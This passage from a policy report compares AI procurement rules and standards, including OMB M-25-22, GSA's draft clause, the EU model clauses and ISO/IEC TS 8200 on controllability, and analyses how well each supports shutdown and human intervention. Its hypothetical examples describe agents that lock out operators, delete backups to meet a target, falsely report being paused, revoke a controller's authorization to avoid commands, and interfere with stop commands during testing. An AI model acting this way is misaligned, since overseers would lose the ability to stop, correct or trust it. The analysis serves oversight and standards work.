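The US rules make little use of the government's leverage as a buyer. The two main texts, a 2025 memorandum from the budget office and a draft contract clause from March 2026, mostly deal with what the agency will use the AI for, how well it works and who owns the data. Neither mentions AGI or sets requirements that depend on how general a system's abilities are.

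### The budget office's memorandum

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum replaced earlier guidance with rules for AI contracts that agencies advertised on or after 30 September 2025, and for older contracts renewed from that date.

The rules don't cover the intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system. They also exempt common commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI functions probably isn't exempt. The rules also don't cover AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, but agencies have to consider whether to make contractors disclose it.

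Under the most useful requirement, agencies must test the systems on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable, and the contract must let them keep monitoring the system afterwards. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use its own data, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the seller. For example, a benefits office could test with 500 old claims that it has kept from the seller. If the seller had those claims, it could train its model on the answers, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well the model would handle new claims.

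The memorandum is stricter about "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as civil rights, credit, employment, critical infrastructure, public safety or sensitive government information. This category could include the agent that moves records overnight and locks out the operator, if the records were sensitive.

Contracts for high-impact uses must also comply with a companion memorandum, M-25-21. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it requires safeguards for human intervention, and agencies must "cease or pause use" of high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum requirements. This makes the agency responsible for deciding to stop using a system, but it doesn't require the seller to build a way to stop an AI agent partway through a task.

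Vought also encourages agencies to require sellers to "roll-back to a previous version" if an update performs badly. That would help with a faulty update, but it wouldn't undo changes the agent had already made to other systems. If the agent had revoked an operator's access to a database, for example, the operator would still be locked out after the agency restored the earlier version.

### GSA's draft contract clause

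The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would bind sellers directly, whereas the memorandum M-25-22 binds agencies. The clause would also make sellers responsible for AI they obtained from someone else. It goes further than the memorandum on control.

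| | M-25-22 | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or general capability | Absent | Absent |
| Autonomy | Nothing specific | Systems that use "agentic processes" must summarise their steps |
| Shutdown | Agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system | The government may suspend use |
| Incident reports | Not required from sellers | Within 72 hours |
| Taking back control | Agencies are encouraged to require a return to an earlier version | Sellers must provide a means of human intervention |

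The draft would require the seller to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". This is the closest either text comes to requiring an off switch. But the details that follow cover only traceability, such as which sources the system used and why it passed a request to one model instead of another. GSA doesn't specify what an intervention has to achieve or how quickly. A seller could plausibly comply with a log and a cancel button that takes effect only after the agent finishes its current task.

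The log also has a weakness, because the AI system would summarise its own steps and could leave out the one that mattered. A record made by separate software would be better evidence.

The agency's legal right to suspend use for "performance issues" is valuable, but if an agent went wrong, the person on duty would also need a working switch to stop it.

GSA takes its definition of an incident from federal information security law. An agent that locked out authorised staff would probably count, while one that wrote a misleading summary of its own work might not. The seller would also have seven days to report any change it identified that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affect lawful use. This requirement is useful because a seller can update a model without any action by the agency.

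Under another term, however, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's own discretionary policies. The government can fairly argue that a software company shouldn't be able to veto lawful government work, but some of those policies may be safeguards. If a seller's policy stopped an AI agent from writing code to disable an audit log, for example, the agency could treat the refusal as a breach of contract. GSA adds that the seller wouldn't have to retrain the model.

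The draft also makes the seller pay the reasonable costs of removing a system, but only if the agency ends the contract because the system violated the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require truthfulness and political neutrality. It has no matching rule for a system that interfered with its operator.

### What sellers changed

GSA had planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts for commercial products and services. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the addition within weeks and gave companies until 3 April to comment. In June, GSA published a revised version, which the law firm PilieroMazza describes as a response to industry's concerns about the clause's scope and feasibility.

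The revised clause, now titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", applies only where a language model processes government data. PubKGroup notes exceptions for AI embedded in commercial products and for incidental uses. The clause would not cover a system that scheduled aircraft repairs with another kind of machine learning, however autonomous that system was. The revised version keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

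Sellers also gained protections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets, a cap on what sellers pay for removing a system, and a written warning with time to fix the problem before the government can end a contract for cause.

The contractors' association PSC (2026), which had commented on the first draft on 20 March, commented again on 3 August. It welcomed that sellers would have to grant the government a narrower licence and that contractors would keep their intellectual property. It still objected to "unworkable" duties for developers of models with downloadable weights.

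That objection has some merit. The clause requires contractors to pass certain duties on to their suppliers. But if a contractor downloads Nvidia's Nemotron and runs it on its own computers, Nvidia may not know that the contractor exists, so it may be unable to report an incident there within 72 hours. The company running the model is better placed to report it.

Two other groups commented on the revised clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) submitted its comments on the same day as PSC. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contracts, so it would affect a large part of the federal market. Contractors would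 have 60 days after final adoption to accept it (Ramsden and Loring, 2026).

The sequence of draft, complaint and revision is good evidence that sellers as a group changed the text, but it doesn't show which company supplied which words. The changes they won concern data, ownership, scope and liability, and have no obvious connection with how any of the sellers describes AGI.

M-25-22's "high-impact" category looks a lot like the rules IBM asked for, and IBM sent the administration its proposals shortly before Vought signed the memorandum, but this doesn't show that IBM influenced it. The category includes all three of IBM's examples of sensitive areas (credit, housing and employment), which US laws against discrimination have covered for decades, so IBM and the budget office could easily have chosen them independently. GSA's audit trail also resembles the "observability" that Gartner recommends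 to private buyers, but programmers kept logs long before either organisation wrote about AI.

### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies in the EU can choose to use the template contract terms in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). According to its disclaimer, the text is a working document and not an official Commission position. But the clauses bind the seller once a public body includes them in a signed contract.

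The authorship of the EU model clauses is easier to trace than that of most of these texts. The 2023 draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, names a single author, Jeroen Naves of the law firm Pels Rijcken. Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* reports that the Commission's industry department and a network of large public buyers helped develop the clauses, partly through two roundtables. The clauses therefore came from a lawyer working with buyers, although AI sellers may have commented on the draft, which invited feedback.

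The European Commission's model contractual clauses for buying AI have two versions, one for uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and a light one for everything else. The light version covers risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and logging, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. The high-risk version follows the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

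This approach is clearer about shutdown than either US text. A contract also adds to the law because a buyer can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. But the approach is still a form of engineering control, so an agent might plan around it.

The choice of version also depends on how the system is used, so whether it is AGI does not matter. A very capable agent used only to move a library's catalogue to a new database would probably get the light version, even though it could work around an operator as easily there as in a hospital.

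The Commission's buyers' community updated the clauses in March 2025. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells called the changes "really minor" and said they mostly updated references to match the final text of the AI Act. He also complained that the new commentary gives buyers little help applying the clauses. This matters especially for oversight because a city still has to decide who will watch the system and when they should step in.

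### IEEE 3119-2025

In May 2025, IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a standard for public bodies buying AI. It is 177 pages long and, unlike the government texts, costs money to read. Public bodies have to follow it only if a law, policy or contract requires them to.

IEEE 3119 gives buyers a process to follow instead of setting terms for sellers. StandICT.eu's *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* lists its five stages as defining the problem, planning, inviting bids, critically evaluating the technology, and carrying out the contract. The evaluation stage, which can include an impact assessment, largely determines what a seller has to show.

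The process is likely to miss any risk the buyer doesn't think of. For example, a transport authority might want an agent to reroute buses. If its planners list unfair service and data leaks as risks but don't consider that the agent might block a dispatcher's override, they are unlikely to ask bidders to test for that.

IEEE says it wrote its standard, *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, because governments increasingly use AI to support or replace decisions that affect people's rights, opportunities and safety, and traditional purchasing wasn't designed for this. It doesn't give AGI as the reason. Waters and Miller raise similar concerns in a chapter on creating a global standard for such purchases. They write about automation that leaves citizens with no remedy and about "the pressures of AI infallibility". The second concern matters for control because an official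 who thinks the system can't be wrong won't use a stop button, even one that works.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A tender can also ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires things like an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers, and an outside auditor can certify that a company complies. (ISO and IEC have separate guidance on whether people can control an AI system.)

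Neither M-25-22 nor GSA's March draft requires this certificate. GSA would accept a seller's existing documents, in line with the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Purchasing departments can still ask for the certificate in tenders because they already ask for similar ones. Many require ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, and can easily add a line about AI to the same questionnaire. Buyers get outside evidence without auditing every bidder, and sellers can show the same certificate to all their customers. A buyer might make the certificate compulsory or award extra points for it.

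But the certificate covers the company, so it provides little information about what a particular model can do. Suppose a supplier tests each new agent 100 times to see whether it interferes with a stop command, and one agent does so twice. The supplier records the result, a manager accepts the risk and the agent goes on sale. An auditor could conclude that the supplier followed the standard, because the standard lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The certificate would be the same if the agent had never interfered, and it could remain valid if the supplier switched to a different model the following week.

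A certificate is still useful, because a company with no system for managing AI might not have run the test at all. But a buyer who cares about control should also ask for the test result, in this case two in 100, and for a new test whenever the model changes.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, directs US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

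"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people, a step beyond AGI. The order instead applies the term to anything that meets the existing legal definition of AI, which Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That definition covers a spam filter, but it might not cover a system that chose its own goals, as Databricks and Mecalux expect AGI to do.

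The new name applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that aren't laws. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. M-25-22 therefore still covers the same systems, and a seller with a signed contract has no new duties.

The law could change later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Only Congress can put that definition into law, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that from next year Congress won't use "SI" for AI in general.

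Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. On 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October it had a new title, "SI.gov", and no longer used "AI", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026) that the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Giella found that the department's page on its Pax Silica supply-chain programme still used both terms.

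Wiley also expected agencies to adopt the new term in solicitations, the documents that invite bids. The clearest purchasing-related example so far comes from a later stage, when the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

Some technology executives quickly adopted the phrase "Super Intelligence". Michael Dell, whose company sells computers and servers, headed a product post "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after Trump's signing. Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" two days later, and Salesforce renamed AIForce that month. Here the government influenced the sellers, and that influence is easier to see than in the purchasing rules.

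California's governor, Gavin Newsom, instead ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A company that sells the same chatbot to both governments may therefore have to call it SI in its federal bid and AI in its California bid. That's mostly a nuisance. A more serious problem would arise if an agency wanted stricter shutdown terms for systems that outperform people at nearly everything, because the usual word for such systems now also covers ordinary software such as spam filters.

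## Standards committees and the meaning of controllability

GSA's draft contract clause would have required sellers to provide a way for humans to intervene, but it didn't specify what an intervention has to achieve. Engineers on standards committees have worked on that problem in far more detail. In April 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a 34-page technical specification on how to control an AI system. The specification is the main evidence against the claim that industry ignores control, because many of the people who write such documents come from companies.

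### How a company employee comes to write a standard

A company's employee usually enters standards work through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or BSI in the UK. The company pays a membership fee and the employee joins the national committee on AI. The national body can then send the employee to two higher committees, SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. JTC 21 is its European counterpart, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.

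*Bias baked in*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025, is the fullest public account of how these committees work. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their companies and try to agree on a text. National delegations then vote on the finished draft. Work often starts with no draft, only an open call for contributions, which favours companies that already have an internal policy to submit. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that the closer a standard is to a company's own policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

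A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm can join only DIN. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point, before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, described similar cases. Such cases are hard to spot because speakers at JTC 21 meetings give their name and country, and consultants don't have to disclose publicly who is paying them.

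An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. Company staff hold several influential posts. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its report, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, but can influence how the committee reaches it.

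### General AI and levels of automation

SC 42's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It defines narrow AI as a system that handles defined tasks to solve a specific problem, and general AI as one that handles a broad range of tasks to a satisfactory standard. It classes the systems of the time as narrow and leaves open whether general AI is feasible. The section on general and narrow AI remains in the French edition, *Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), which ISO and IEC corrected in December 2025.

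This definition is easier to meet than most of those in the company explainers. A chatbot that drafts contracts, explains test results and debugs code arguably handles a broad range of tasks to a satisfactory standard, so it might count as general AI. The chatbot would not qualify under McKinsey's checklist, which requires a robot hand.

ISO/IEC 22989 grades automation separately, on a scale from 0 to 6.

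| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator has full control |
| 1. Assistance | Helps an operator |
| 2. Partial automation | Runs some functions automatically while an external agent stays in control |
| 3. Conditional automation | Performs a specific job continuously, with an external agent ready to take over |
| 4. High automation | Does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
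| 5. Full automation | Can do its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6. Autonomy | Can change its own goals or area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight |

Generality and automation can vary independently. A system that drafts replies on any subject for a person to send is at level 1, while a narrow program that runs a pumping station on its own could be at level 5. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separated capability from autonomy. Databricks and Mecalux did not, because they expect AGI to set its own goals, which would put it at level 6 by definition.

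The vocabulary's definition of general AI leaves out control, but a separate section defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a person or another external agent intervene in how the system works.

### What counts as control

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which engineers call TS 8200, takes its definition of control from a 2017 engineering vocabulary. It defines control as "monitoring of system output to compare with expected output" and correcting the system when the two differ. The controller is an "authorized human or another external agent", so it can be a program. ISO and IEC deliberately do not specify who or what the controller should be.

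An AI system is controllable if it represents its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The specification breaks controllability down into parts that an engineer can design and test. The table illustrates each part with an invented agent that edits customer records.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
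| State | A stage of the system's operation | "Reading", "editing" or "paused" |
| Control point | A part of the interface where a controller can act | A pause button |
| Span of control | The control points available for a particular purpose | Pause and undo, but not the price settings |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | A supervisor logs in and the system confirms it |
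| Disengagement | A controller releases them | The scheduling program lets go of the pause button |
| Transfer | The change from one controller to another | The program hands over to the supervisor |
| Cost of control | Time, energy and other resources, plus side effects | Late orders while the agent is paused |

ISO and IEC recommend that designers define states that are meaningful for the system's task, last long enough to test, and can be observed by qualified people, for example through logs. They accept that designers will sometimes be unable to do this. Nobody can determine every possible output of a deep learning model in advance, so such a system can always have states that its designers haven't identified. The specification therefore counts uncertain states as unsafe.

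The specification also separates safety from success. In its example, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The system has failed, but it isn't in an unsafe state. A system can also succeed at its task unsafely, like the agent that met its target for a storage bill by deleting backups. An engineer who followed the specification would have a reason to check for safe states as well as the bill, but someone would still have to recognize that deleting the backups was unsafe.

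Some side effects, such as a drilled hole, can't be undone by stopping the machine. ISO and IEC warn about this particularly in manufacturing and material processing.

TS 8200 also has levels of controllability, which are separate from the automation levels in ISO/IEC 22989. The separation is useful because controllability matters at every level of automation, and a system that runs unattended may still stop immediately when told to. TS 8200 has separate requirements for systems that keep learning after release. These systems need extra care because earlier tests of whether they stop on command may no longer be accurate.

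The specification distinguishes functional from non-functional tests. For the records agent, a functional test could check that the pause button works, and a non-functional test could measure how long pausing takes when the agent is busy. The specification also distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its own specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets the need it was built for. The validation section includes retrospective validation, and the annexes give example verification and validation reports.

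The project was concerned with safety from the start. BSI's page on the proposal warned of "bad consequences" if an AI system could make wrong decisions without outside intervention. ISO/IEC's draft *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (late 2023) already had the same outline as the published text. Most of the final edits visible in the opening pages are small wording changes, but one extended the stated purpose from the safety of users to the safety of "users and other persons".

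In ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, "controllability" instead means the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", on a scale from generally controllable to difficult or uncontrollable. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this assumes an attentive driver, which self-driving cars don't have. They want the definition to include the car's own ability to fall back to safety and how predictable the car is to other people. TS 8200 avoids the problem by letting another system be the controller, but calling a product "controllable" then doesn't guarantee that a person can stop it.

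ISO and IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. "Prerequisite" is accurate because oversight takes more than working controls. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) divides oversight into understanding, monitoring and intervention. A supervisor with a perfect log and pause button could still not understand that the agent was doing something wrong.

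### Ten actions a second and a 30-second handover

A hypothetical example shows why the time and uncertainty involved in a handover matter. The records agent takes ten actions a second, and 2% of them are irreversible, such as emails to customers. When it reaches a case it can't resolve, it calls a supervisor, who needs 30 seconds to log in, read the agent's state and confirm the takeover.

| Design (invented figures) | Actions before the supervisor takes over | Irreversible actions, on average |
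|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps working at full speed | 300 | 6 |
| The agent slows to one action a second | 30 | 0.6 |
| The agent pauses within 0.2 seconds | 2 | 0.04 |

Under the specification's definitions, a handover only changes who holds the controls. If the agent is still working after 30 seconds and the supervisor takes another five seconds to press pause, the agent performs 50 more actions, so pausing it before the handover is much safer than pausing it after.

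Noticing a fault can add as much delay as the handover. If the agent doesn't detect its own fault and the supervisor checks the log once a minute, a fault that starts at a random moment will run for an average of 30 seconds, or 300 actions, before anyone sees it. Pausing within 0.2 seconds then reduces the total from 600 actions to 302, which still leaves many damaged records. An automatic check that caught the fault within a second would reduce it to about 12. Observing the system's state can therefore matter more than how quickly the agent can be paused.

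The agent also loses working time when it pauses. If it calls for help 40 times a day and each pause lasts 90 seconds, it loses an hour, or 36,000 actions. A manager might respond by making it call less often. ISO and IEC tell designers to estimate such losses, which is sensible because people tend to switch off a control that interrupts them too much.

An average also hides uncertainty. If one handover in 50 takes four minutes because the supervisor is away from the desk, an agent that keeps working will take 2,400 actions before the supervisor takes over. The agent can add uncertainty too, since it might pause after taking money from one account but before adding it to another. The specification includes the idea of an atomic operation, which the system performs either completely or not at all. If the transfer is atomic, the supervisor never has to take over when it is half finished.

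This applies whether or not the agent is an AGI. It would be useful to any company whose agent acts faster than a human can, and it is far more specific than anything about control in the explainers from AWS, Databricks, Bain and Mecalux.

### An agent that hides its state or resists a handover

The framework works best if the AI system cooperates with its controller or at least doesn't work against it. An agent that hid its state or ignored instructions would not meet the specification's conditions for controllability, so a company that followed the specification couldn't honestly describe that agent as controllable. In the specification, ISO and IEC also define one form of loss of control, an "out of control state" in which a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions".

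It can be difficult to find out what state a system is in. ISO and IEC list three ways to observe it: requesting values from the system, receiving signals from it, and watching its physical behaviour. An agent that could manipulate its own reports might return "paused" while it was still editing a database. Uncertain states count as unsafe, but a controller that believed the false report wouldn't treat the state as uncertain. The database's own record of edits would be a better check, if the agent can't change it.

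ISO and IEC list interrupted communication, defects, limited resources and security problems as causes of an out of control state. They add that there may be others, so their list doesn't exclude an agent that works against its controller. But an engineer planning tests from this list would probably cut the network cable and overload the processor, and wouldn't give the agent a task it could finish only by blocking a handover.

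The definition of a controller creates a subtler problem because it covers only *authorized* people and agents. Suppose the agent moving records overnight revokes the operator's access. The operator is then no longer authorized, so the agent can refuse their next command without disobeying a controller. A company could fix this by adding a rule that the agent may never change who is authorized to control it.

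ISO and IEC treat a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and an external one that makes it controllable. This is good design if the AI can't alter the system that controls it. A robot arm with a stop button meets this condition because its program has no access to the button. An agent with administrator rights may not meet it, so the company has to limit the agent's permissions to ensure that it does.

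A company could fill these gaps without abandoning the framework. It could easily add tests for resistance to the tests for speed, which would still be useful because even a perfectly obedient agent needs a quick stop and a clear handover. TS 8200 is therefore strong evidence that engineers in industry think seriously about control, but weaker evidence that they have prepared for an agent that plans to evade it.

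### How widely companies use the specification

There is little public evidence that anyone uses the document. It is voluntary, and ISO/IEC, which sell it for 159 Swiss francs, describe it mainly as guidance. The Swedish standards body SIS thought it worth adopting and published an identical edition, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), but that isn't evidence that any Swedish company follows it.

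Researchers have mentioned the specification only briefly. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes it in one sentence, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists it as a reference. Neither paper is evidence that a manufacturer has timed a handover. Companies may well use the specification without saying so, since engineers rarely publish their test plans, but a customer can't assume that they use it.

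A buyer could change this by naming the specification in a contract. A clause that says only "the system shall be controllable" is hard to enforce. Both sides would have something to check if the contract required the agent to pause within 0.2 seconds and the seller to provide a test report in the format of the annexes.

### How a harmonised standard gets legal force

A company that follows TS 8200 gets no legal protection for doing so. Europe's harmonised standards are different because they help companies comply with the law. The European Commission set out the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

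- The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers particular legal requirements.
- JTC 21 drafts it, while Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law.
- Anyone interested can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.
- The Commission checks the result against the law and its original request.
- If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

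From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". The European Parliament and member states can still object to the standard. A maker of recruitment software could ignore a cited standard on human oversight, but it would have to show another way that it met the law. Most companies will probably follow the standard because that is easier, so its writers have a lot of influence over what oversight means in practice.

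The Commission's request for AI standards covers human oversight, along with subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. JTC 21 was running late, and as of February 2026 the Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act. A review of all the drafts a year earlier found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together.

The Commission's checklist for that review covers whether requirements are clear, tests are reproducible, and rules apply to the product instead of the company's competence or resources. This is encouraging for anyone who cares about control, because "the agent stops within 0.2 seconds" would fit these criteria much better than "the provider has a policy on stopping agents". Separately, the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that some purchasing departments ask for, couldn't meet the AI Act's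 requirement for a quality management system. It found that the standard and the Act differ in their overall aims and in how they define risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is about risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles.

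| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee's members. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one each. IBM, Microsoft and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, and Amazon had two. The committee's work includes human oversight, but the explainer from Amazon's subsidiary AWS mentions no risks from AGI.

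Corporate Europe Observatory opposes corporate influence over EU rules, as the title *Bias baked in* makes clear, but it acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership. It sees no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others. That is doubtful, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise membership on LinkedIn.

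The count makes a large business presence certain but doesn't establish a majority, because the list is missing some members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If it were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, 57 would be missing. If none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, the share from business would be 78 out of 200, or 39%. If all of them did, it would be 135 out of 200, or about 68%.

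The Commission's own statements leave it unclear whether industry holds a majority. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was "the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire's results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

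Both claims could be true of the same committee, depending on how consultants are classified. Suppose that 200 members include 90 company employees, 30 self-employed consultants, and 80 people from universities, governments and civil society. Business has 120 members, or 60%, if consultants count as business, while the non-industry side has 110, or 55%, if they count as independents. The Commission's reply doesn't define "independents" or give a response rate, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

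### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission wasn't ensuring transparency, openness and accountability. It wanted experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents to be public. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. A 2024 court ruling requires finished harmonised standards to be available to the public, but the Commission argued that the ruling doesn't cover drafts because they aren't yet part of EU law. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude companies that make AI and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a reasonable argument against banning members with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker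 one against naming their employers. The Commission also said that the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, responded in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's role but that important questions about transparency remained, and she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

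The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Her announcement two days later emphasised that request in its headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

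Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the European Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standards with one that includes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal. EU lawmakers still have to agree on it.

### What membership shows about the text

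Membership figures show who could influence a standard, but not what members wrote or whether two employees of the same company agree. They also count an expert who drafts a chapter the same as one who never attends, which is a serious flaw if only a few people do the writing.

A dispute inside JTC 21 suggests that headcount doesn't decide everything. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The committee instead agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays.

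SC 42's membership is an even weaker guide to the content of its standards. People who knew both committees described it as almost entirely big technology companies, yet it produced TS 8200. Industry may influence how binding a text is more than what it covers. The same expert said that requirements cost companies a lot of money, and that lobbying often kept international standards to recommendations. Much of TS 8200 describes what designers "can" or "should" do, although it also has a section of requirements.

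Comparing successive drafts of the human oversight standard with each company's comments would give better evidence. If a draft required an agent to stop within a second, and the final text required it to stop within "a reasonable time", outsiders could see who had asked for the change. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so only people inside those bodies can currently make this comparison.

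## Siemens and the exemption of machinery from the EU AI Act

Machine makers argued that their products should be exempt from most of the EU AI Act, partly because Europe's harmonised standards for AI were late. The EU granted the exemption in July 2026. Machinery law now covers AI in machines, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to it. Siemens, the German maker of factory controls, trains and industrial software, was one of the most prominent critics of the old rules.

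### AI defined by where it works

Siemens talks about "industrial AI" rather than AGI. In The Verge's *Siemens CEO Roland Busch’s mission to automate everything*, a long interview from February 2026, Busch never mentions AGI, although IBM's Krishna had given his odds on it on the same podcast. Siemens's announcement of its AI agent for engineers doesn't mention AGI either. In *The Next Stage of Growth*, a speech to shareholders that same month, Busch (2026) compared AI with electricity and promised "a universal AI model for industry", which is meant for only one part of the economy despite the word "universal".

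Siemens's glossary defines industrial AI as AI used in industry, infrastructure, mobility and healthcare, and separately defines "industrial-grade AI" as AI that is reliable, secure and trustworthy enough for those settings. The first definition depends on where a system is used, whereas McKinsey's checklist for AGI depends on what a system can do. The same language model could be consumer AI when used to plan a holiday and industrial AI when used to diagnose a stalled conveyor belt.

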